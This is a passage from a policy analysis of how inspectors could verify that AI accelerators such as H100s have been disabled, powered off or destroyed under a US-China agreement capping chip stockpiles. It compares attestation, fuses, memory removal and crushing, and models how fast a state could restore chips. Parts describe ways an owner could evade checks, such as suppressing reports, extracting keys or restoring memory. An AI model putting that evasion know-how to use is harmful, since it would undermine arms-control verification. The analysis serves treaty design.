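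- readings taken directly from the fuses by read-only code, not from registers that later firmware could change;
- the state of any debugging or factory mode that could bypass the fuses;
- the lowest firmware version that the chip will accept;
- an identifier for the exact design that the factory built.

Some chips already report parts of this list. The ConnectX-9 reports the minimum security version of its firmware, one of the few reported values that restrict what a chip can do in future. However, the manufacturer could still sign a newer version without the limit.

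The attestation format of Arm, a British chip designer, offers a model for the design identifier. According to Arm's *Initial Attestation report*, an optional "hardware version" field links a report to the layout file used to manufacture the chip. The format also includes the chip's life-cycle state, and a verifier should trust the report only if the chip is in one of two approved states. An agreement could add a "disabled" state, which the chip would enter permanently when its owner blew a fuse.

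Nvidia could perhaps add the plain values to existing accelerators through a firmware update. But the update would run in the replaceable part of the firmware, so a later update could falsify the values. Read-only code that reads the fuses directly would require a new die. Ansari cites an estimate that governance mechanisms on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began at the end of 2026, this would take until between 2032 and 2034. Most of the chips that an agreement would need to disable before then already exist.

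### Chips that cannot report

The most thoroughly disabled chips cannot produce an attestation report. A drilled-through or crushed accelerator has no working key to sign one, and an H100 without its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) might not start. Attestation is therefore least able to confirm the marks that are hardest to reverse.

A missing report does not show that a chip has been disabled, because its owner can stop the reports by pulling out a cable. Confidential computing does not prevent this. Gu and colleagues note that it protects the secrecy and integrity of data but not the availability of the system, so whoever controls the server can block the chip's reports at any time.

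The point can be put as odds. Suppose that an inspector starts with some belief about whether a chip is disabled or is a working chip that the owner is hiding:

odds after a missing report = odds before × (chance of no report from a disabled chip / chance of no report from a hidden working chip)

If the owner never lets a hidden, working chip report, silence is certain whether a chip is hidden or disabled, so it does not change the odds between the two. An agreement should therefore keep counting any chip that does not report until inspectors have physical evidence that it is disabled.

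Attestation can still help with these chips if it happens before they are disabled. An inspector could obtain a final signed report from a working accelerator, photograph the package's physical fingerprint, and then watch the owner remove the memory. The report would tie that fingerprint to a genuine chip with a particular identity.

Some boards carry a separate security controller that could still report after the accelerator has stopped working. Gu and colleagues describe one, Microchip's CEC1736, which checks the accelerator's firmware before it starts. It might be able to report that the accelerator no longer responds, but it could not distinguish a dead accelerator from an unplugged one. Because the two are separate parts, the owner could also move the accelerator elsewhere and leave the controller behind.

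### Keys and rival states

Nvidia does nearly everything that makes an attestation report from its accelerators believable. It designs the chip, provides its secret key, issues the certificates, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. A customer can run the check on its own machine, but according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, even then the check uses Nvidia's online services for reference values and revocation. Intel describes a system with two independent verifiers, its own and Nvidia's, but only Nvidia's checks the accelerator.

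This arrangement is reasonable for a cloud customer, who has to trust Nvidia anyway. Under an agreement between the United States and China, it would give an American company control over the evidence, with consequences that depend on who owns the chips.

If the chips were in American data centres, China would have to rely on an American company for evidence that they were disabled. The US government could order Nvidia to sign firmware that reported 40 active core blocks while 132 were running, and to publish a matching reference value. The signatures would all be valid, so China could detect the deception only by testing or dissecting chips, which it could do without the attestation reports.

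If the chips were in China, the United States would have good reason to trust the reports, since the owner could not easily get Nvidia to sign false firmware. China would worry that Nvidia could revoke the certificates of properly disabled chips, which would make their reports fail. Nvidia can also put a certificate on hold, which suspends it without cancelling it and adds a warning to the results. A revocation or a hold would not necessarily stop a chip from computing, but either could make China appear to be violating an agreement that relied on the reports.

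Chinese companies already use Nvidia's attestation system. Alibaba Cloud, for example, offers its customers a signed report on the accelerator's hardware and firmware. The companies use the system to protect customers from interference by the cloud operator, so this does not suggest that the Chinese government would accept the reports as treaty evidence.

Hygon, a Chinese maker of server processors, has its own attestation scheme. Its security processor produces the reports, as the published code in its *csv_rs/api/guest/types.rs* shows. If Chinese accelerators had a similar scheme, American inspectors would in turn depend on a Chinese company's keys.

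#### Reducing the dependence on the manufacturer

A treaty partner could download and keep Nvidia's reference files without any new hardware. *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes a service that lists these files by product and firmware release. With its own archive, the partner could notice if Nvidia replaced a file and could continue checking reports if Nvidia shut the service down.

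Inspectors could also record the public half of each chip's Device Identity Key at the first inspection, so that they could recognise the chip on later visits even if Nvidia had revoked its certificate. Identification would then not depend on Nvidia, but the partner would still have to trust Nvidia's firmware to measure the chip accurately.

A chip can also be fingerprinted without a manufacturer's key. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, wrote a program that measures how long each core block takes to read from different regions of memory. The pattern of delays is a stable fingerprint of the individual chip, and a verifier can check the result without having an accelerator. They designed it for customers whose rented accelerators offer no signed report. On a chip declared disabled, the program would show which core blocks responded, but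 as with any performance test, a block that did not respond might only be switched off temporarily. Blowing more core fuses would change the fingerprint, so inspectors would have to record it again afterwards.

A jointly inspected design would do more. Ansari describes a governance hardware proposal that recommends an open design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, for the security processor. Engineers from both states could then check the design for hidden ways to change a setting or falsify a report. The two states could also share control of the keys by each signing the chip's certificate, so that a report would need a certificate signed by both. A joint body could publish the reference values and decide on revocations.

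Sharing control would also partly address a political objection. Ansari argues that many states would not accept one party having the power to disable chips remotely. Attestation does not require that power, but control over revocation is a milder form of it, because one side could discredit the other's chips.

Publishing the design would not show that the factory had followed it. A chip could contain an extra circuit and still report the correct design identifier. Inspectors would have to dissect a random sample of chips and compare them with the published layout, using the same electron microscopes and sample sizes as for blown fuses. They would also need to know that nobody had copied the secret keys at the factory. A chip could instead generate its own key from tiny manufacturing differences in its circuits, as Sandia's seal does, although Ansari reports that using this technique to identify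 accelerators needs more research.

Both sides would also need to inspect the circuits between the fuses and the cores, which lie outside the security processor, before a signed fuse reading could support a claim that the chip is permanently disabled. But Nvidia or a Chinese designer would probably refuse to open the whole chip to a rival.

### Physical access and the security record

Ansari describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips. SGX, Intel's older technology for protected computing, suffered a series of security flaws over several years, which Ansari treats as a warning about how hard such systems are to secure.

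In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix reported that an attacker with physical access could extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD server processors, and that this also undermined attestation of Nvidia's accelerators. Intel (2025) replied that it still considers such physical attacks outside what its products are designed to resist. AMD took the same view, and SC Media reported that neither company plans to issue a fix.

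The companies' reply is defensible for cloud computing, where locked doors and staff checks limit who can touch a server. But under an agreement on disabled chips, the attacker could be the owner, who can work on the servers for as long as it likes.

The weakness found in 2025 arises because Nvidia's accelerator attestation relies on the server's processor as a starting point for trust. It matters less in a treaty inspection, because inspectors could connect their own computer to the accelerator and would not need the owner's processor. They would still depend on the accelerator's own key staying secret.

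There is little public evidence on that point. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that involve opening the package, because these are difficult and likely to ruin the chip. A state with a large stockpile could accept those losses, but every H100 has its own key, so the state would have to extract the key of each chip it wanted to impersonate. To hide a cluster as large as DeepSeek's, it would need 2,048 keys. A flaw in the firmware that produces the reports would be much worse, since the owner could use it on every chip of the model.

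Outsiders have trouble looking for such flaws. Gu and colleagues could not establish from public material which of two processors on the H100 produces the report, because Nvidia's talks and patents differ on this point. They also scanned the chip's control registers from the server's side. In confidential mode, the chip hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and most of these have no public description. The team reported its security findings to Nvidia and called on the company to explain why those registers need to stay exposed.

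Attestation will also become less reliable with age. The chip's cryptographic methods are partly built into its hardware, so if researchers broke one of them, owners might have to replace the chips to restore trust in the reports. Data centres can accept that risk because they replace accelerators every few years. A chip that leaves the count under an agreement might be stored for much longer, and its last signed report would have to remain convincing for as long as the agreement lasted. Inspectors could reduce the risk by keeping their own dated copy of each report, which nobody could forge afterwards even if the signature method failed.

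## Design studies: disabling, powering off or destroying chips under an AI agreement

Published proposals for AI agreements mostly regulate how chips are used. Owners would declare their accelerators, keep them where inspectors can reach them and hold training runs below an agreed size. Chips would stay under these controls for their whole lives, so the proposals have little need for a way to convert chips and remove them from the count. An agreement that capped stockpiles would need such a procedure, and the proposals describe only parts of one.

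### Rules for chips that go out of service

The most explicit rule is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

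Article V of the draft treats broken, surplus and out-of-service chips as working chips until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision, and they need permission to salvage or resell the parts. An owner could not explain a missing accelerator by claiming that it had failed, or quietly keep the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from a scrapped package.

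The article also accepts "rendering permanently inoperable" as an alternative to destruction, but it leaves the approved methods to an annex that nobody has written yet, so it contains no test of permanence. New START's phrase "disabled beyond repair" had the same weakness.

The draft does set a numerical limit that a reduced chip would have to meet. It requires monitoring for any group of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) above 253,184 or memory above 1,280 gigabytes, the equivalent of 16 H100s. The table applies this rule to converted H100s, with TPP calculated from the active cores. A fused chip in the table has 30 of its 132 core blocks left.

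| Chip | TPP, relative to an H100 | Memory, relative to an H100 | Most chips an owner could keep together unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact H100 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Fused | 0.23 | 1 | 16 |
| All HBM removed | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Fused, with one HBM stack left | 0.23 | 0.2 | 70 |

An owner would have to both fuse some cores and remove some memory to gain anything. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to stop owners from spreading a prohibited training run across many small groups of chips. The rule is sensible for fused chips, which still run existing models well, but it overcounts chips without HBM, which can hardly train anything.

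Baker describes a hypothetical agreement in which accelerators would be allowed only in production plants, data centres, storage sites, elimination facilities or transit between them. A chip would leave the accounts at an elimination facility, which might melt it down to recover the metals. Baker's main worry is that an owner could report chips as melted but divert them. Inspectors would watch the work, and cameras would record it when they were away.

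As an alternative, Baker suggests making owners store chips until they are obsolete and only then eliminate them. This would make diversion pointless by the time it became easy. But the chips would still be useful for most of the storage period and would have to stay in the count until it ended.

Baker's agreement would also require chips to keep design features that help to verify how they are being used, and inspectors would check random samples for tampering. Although Baker does not propose it, an agreement could treat a blown fuse as another required feature, so that a restored chip would fail the check.

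*How to Catch a GPU* sorts the measures in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, into 34 categories. None is for converting or destroying a declared chip. Inspectors who found hidden chips would bring them under monitoring or have them dismantled, but the study does not define dismantling. Ansari's list of 20 hardware mechanisms includes a registry that would follow each chip from the factory to its destruction, but it does not include conversion. The details of one proposal could include a rule that categories this broad don't show, but no standard for converted chips appears in the articles of the MIRI draft, in Baker's scheme or in either list.

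### Limits on chips that stay in service

Article VII of the MIRI draft lets the technical body limit a chip's speed, its memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips and the precision of its numbers. The restricted chips would stay declared and monitored, so the limits are a condition of use and do not remove chips from the count. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, five of the eight proposals include limits on bandwidth between chips. Only the MIRI draft and Scher and Thiergart's study include limits on speed or precision.

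Precision limits would help separate AI from scientific work, which often needs longer numbers, but would do much less to separate training a model from running one. Scher and Thiergart rate precision as an unreliable signal for telling the two apart, since developers already train large models with 8-bit numbers. They also doubt signals based on how busy a chip is, because a state could accept 20 per cent slower training to make it look like ordinary use.

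Firmware could impose more specific rules, such as refusing any training job that runs on more than 16 accelerators. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing this firmware would take two to five years, and they think the rules would be very hard to enforce on existing chips. Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust a model's weights, might be impossible to block because its arithmetic resembles that of permitted work.

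Scher and Thiergart come closest to setting a standard when they discuss chips built only to run models. They suggest that a data centre could be left out of further monitoring if its chips were bad enough at training. Not all current products qualify. Amazon designed its Inferentia chip for running models, but a blog post that Scher and Thiergart cite describes training on it. A better candidate would be a chip that can do its operations only in a fixed order. This standard is for new designs, but negotiators could adapt it to converted chips by measuring how much slower they train than intact ones.

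#### Flexible guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would restrict a chip without removing anything from it. The design adds a secure processor to each accelerator and seals both in an enclosure that ruins the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could count operations, limit which other chips the accelerator exchanges data with, or stop work when a licence expires. An international body could change the rules later. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing accelerators.

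Such a guarantee would let owners keep using their chips at full speed for permitted work. But the chip keeps all its cores and memory, and it would regain its full use as soon as someone defeated the secure processor or a party stopped enforcing the rules. An agreement that capped stockpiles should therefore still count it, though the parties might accept a higher cap if every counted chip had a guarantee. Ansari adds that the secure processor is a single point of failure, that nobody has published how much performance the chip would lose by passing all its traffic through it, and that strong physical security could take several years.

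#### Evidence of tampering

Ansari's case for tamper-evident hardware depends on who is attacking. Companies that want to avoid licensing costs would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, which existing security techniques can address. Well-funded non-state groups could also extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use, or disrupt a licence check with voltage spikes. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wires and edit its circuits with an ion beam. Ansari argues that even a state is unlikely to find it economical to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and that a cross-section of a sampled chip or an inconsistency in the registry could expose the tampering. A hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture would be more dangerous because it would be in every chip.

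This reasoning applies well to some conversions. X-rays would reveal HBM that an owner had put back, and a microscope could find the marks left by circuit edits. But switching cores back on through software might leave no physical trace. Ansari's economic argument is also weaker for repairs that ordinary technicians can do, such as those on the CMP 170HX mining card.

### Conversion, power-off and destruction

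Owners can still earn money from converted chips, which would make an agreement easier to sign. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 50,000 would cost about $1.6 billion. Fused H100s could still do much of their commercial work, because running existing models depends more on memory than on arithmetic speed.

The main argument against fusing is that fused chips can still run existing models. Fifty thousand of them could run a very large number of copies, including for military purposes. Scher and colleagues judged that as of August 2025 running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. Removing the HBM avoids this problem, but the economic argument no longer applies because the stripped chip does almost no useful work.

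Power-off is the quickest option. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could be ready to verify it in less than a year. Inspectors would watch the site's power draw, account for its backup generators and perhaps use thermal cameras, without learning what the chips had been doing. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a complete shutdown as the last resort that still works when other monitoring leaves doubt, since an operator can cut power to a whole site from a single point. Article VII of the MIRI draft requires a shutdown wherever the technical body can't otherwise rule out prohibited use, and inspectors or approved devices would have to verify it continually.

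Verification would be easier if the owner shut down whole buildings. If 500 accelerators started up in a building that should draw almost nothing, their half-megawatt load would be easy to detect. The same load would be lost in normal variation if the owner had instead switched off half the chips in every building. Shutting down a building would also stop any ordinary computers in it, which is one reason to house accelerators separately.

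An operator can turn a powered-off chip back on, so the chip should stay in the count, like a missile in storage. Keeping chips off also becomes expensive over time. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring hardware to take two to five years to develop, and accelerators typically last only a few years. An owner who kept chips off until the hardware was ready would lose most of the chips' commercial value, and the other side would still have to guard them.

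Destruction needs the least checking afterwards. Scher and colleagues say it would also lengthen the time a state needed to break out of an agreement, because making new chips is slow and conspicuous. But they decided against destroying all existing chips because inspectors could track them and verify their use, so the extra time did not clearly justify the loss. That argument is weaker against destroying only one state's surplus, since most of the benefits of AI would continue.

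Inspectors still have some difficult work to do before a chip is destroyed, because an owner could crush broken or counterfeit packages and keep the real ones, and the fragments might not show it. Like removing memory, destroying chips would hurt China more than the United States, which could replace the hardware more easily if the agreement collapsed. China would therefore have good reason to prefer an option that did not destroy the hardware.

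A state could use these options in sequence, powering off its surplus chips on the day the agreement began and then converting or destroying them in batches. Each chip would stay in the count until inspectors had accepted its conversion or destruction.

### Removing 50,000 accelerators from the count

Suppose a state holds 100,000 H100s and an agreement caps it at 50,000. New START's sequence of notification, exhibition, inspection and later checks could apply as follows to chips with blown fuses, chips without HBM and crushed chips. The example assumes that the manufacturer enables the owner to blow the fuses.

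| Step | Fused chips | Chips without HBM | Crushed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Serial numbers, settings to change, circuit documents | Serial numbers, destination of the 250,000 removed memory stacks | Serial numbers, place, type of crusher |
| Exhibition | Laboratory dissects several chips and traces the circuits from fuse to core | Inspectors open and X-ray a few packages | Inspectors watch a trial and examine the fragments |
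| Inspection | Laboratory dissects a random sample | Inspectors X-ray a random sample and count the stacks | Inspectors identify each chip, then watch the crushing |
| Later checks | New random sample at each visit | Seals on the crates, with occasional samples | None for the chips |

Most of the difficulty with fused chips comes at the exhibition. If the laboratory finds that software could bypass the fuses, or the manufacturer refuses to supply the circuit documents, the other side has no good reason to accept that any of the 50,000 chips are disabled. To avoid a dispute like the one over Trident tubes, a chip agreement should require both sides to accept the method before the owner applies it to the whole stock.

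New START gave inspectors 30 days to look at each converted bomber. The equivalent for chips would be 30 days for each batch. If the owner presented all 50,000 chips together, a sample of 299 would probably expose cheating on 1 per cent of them. If the owner presented ten batches of 5,000, and inspectors wanted the same assurance about each batch, they would need to sample nearly ten times as many chips in total.

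Crushing allows a complete check. At 1,000 chips a day, the work would take 50 days, with one chip going into the crusher about every 29 seconds of an eight-hour shift. Inspectors could not examine a package properly in that time, so they would have to identify each chip beforehand, while it still worked, and keep it in their custody until it is crushed.

#### Stock restored after three months

Now suppose that the state decides to break the agreement. The number of chips it restores is:

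restored = chips attempted per day × share that work × (days elapsed − days of preparation)

The result cannot exceed 50,000. The rates in the next table are hypothetical. For chips without HBM, 70 per cent of the packages are assumed to work after reassembly, roughly what a 95 per cent success rate at each packaging step would give. The last column shows when the state would have 2,048 working chips, the number DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The table also includes unplugged chips for comparison.

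| Chips | Assumed restoration | Restored after 90 days | Total working stock | Day when 2,048 work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused, circuits sound | Impossible without new dies | 0 | 50,000 | Never |
| Fused, repair by hand | 30 days' preparation, then 100 a day | 6,000 | 56,000 | 51 |
| Fused, software flaw | 30 days' preparation, then 5,000 a day | 50,000 | 100,000 | 31 |
| HBM removed, small packaging line | 60 days' preparation, then 100 attempts a day | 2,100 | 52,100 | 90 |
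| HBM removed, large packaging line | 30 days' preparation, then 500 attempts a day | 21,000 | 71,000 | 36 |
| Crushed | Impossible without new dies and HBM | 0 | 50,000 | Never |
| Unplugged | No preparation, 10,000 a day | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

Anywhere from none to all of the chips marked by a blown fuse can be restored, depending on the circuits around the fuse. The exhibition therefore matters more for fused chips than any later count.

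For chips without HBM, the result depends on supplies. The large line would use 150,000 memory stacks in the 60 days and might ruin 9,000 logic dies. It would make 500 attempts a day, less than a quarter of Huawei's capacity for making the Ascend 910C, so a large state could have the packaging capacity. The agreement would therefore depend on controlling the memory. The 250,000 stacks removed during the conversion would be more than enough to supply the line, so inspectors should have them destroyed at the same time.

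Whether restored chips matter depends on where the state uses them. A further 2,100 chips would add only 4 per cent to a declared stock of 50,000, but they might be the only ones available for a prohibited training run if inspectors monitor the declared chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, training with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 2,048 would take less than six days.

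Monthly inspections might therefore come too late. If the state repaired chips by hand, it would have 2,048 working chips on day 51 and could finish such a run by day 57. Inspectors arriving on day 60 would almost certainly find a restored chip in a sample of 299, since 3,000 of the 50,000 would be working by then, but the run could already be over. Seals and cameras that reported immediately would reveal the violation sooner. Inspectors would get little warning from the 30 or 60 days of preparation, because a state could look for a flaw or build a packaging line before it touched any of the disabled chips.

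### Where the comparison with bombers fails

The Air Force converted 41 B-52Hs, while the example involves about 50,000 chips, roughly 1,200 times as many. At an hour per chip, checking them all once would take one inspector about 25 years of working time. Inspectors therefore have to accept a small chance of missing some cheating, a risk that New START's parties could largely avoid. But a few restored chips matter much less than a few restored bombers.

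A restored bomber needs a runway, where satellites can see it, but restored accelerators need only electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, equivalent to 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. The 21,000 chips from the large packaging line would exceed that threshold if they were all in one place. The 2,100 from the small line would draw about 2 megawatts, and their cooling equipment would look like that of a hospital or a hotel.

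Because chips are small, a state could also cheat by using undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a world stock of 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It estimates that much of the rest is also traceable but that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for. A state that could get 2,000 of those would not need to restore disabled ones. Very strict checks on conversions would then be wasted unless the agreement also improved the search for undeclared chips.

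Disabled chips also differ from converted bombers because their parts can be used to build more of them. The logic die and memory stacks of a stripped H100 can go into accelerators that were never in the declared stock, whereas the switch and connectors removed from a B-52H cannot make another bomber. The MIRI draft deals with this by restricting salvage and monitoring the factories that make HBM and logic dies. A stockpile cap would need both measures, because counting finished accelerators would miss the parts.

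A fused accelerator keeps some of the computing performance that made it count, whereas a bomber that cannot use nuclear weapons contributes nothing to the mission it was counted for. In the example, the 50,000 fused chips have the TPP of about 11,400 intact H100s. Together with the 50,000 chips left intact, they would put the state 23 per cent over a cap equal to the TPP of 50,000 H100s, even if it restored none of them. To meet a cap on total TPP by fusing alone, the state would have to convert about 64,700 chips and keep 35,300 intact.
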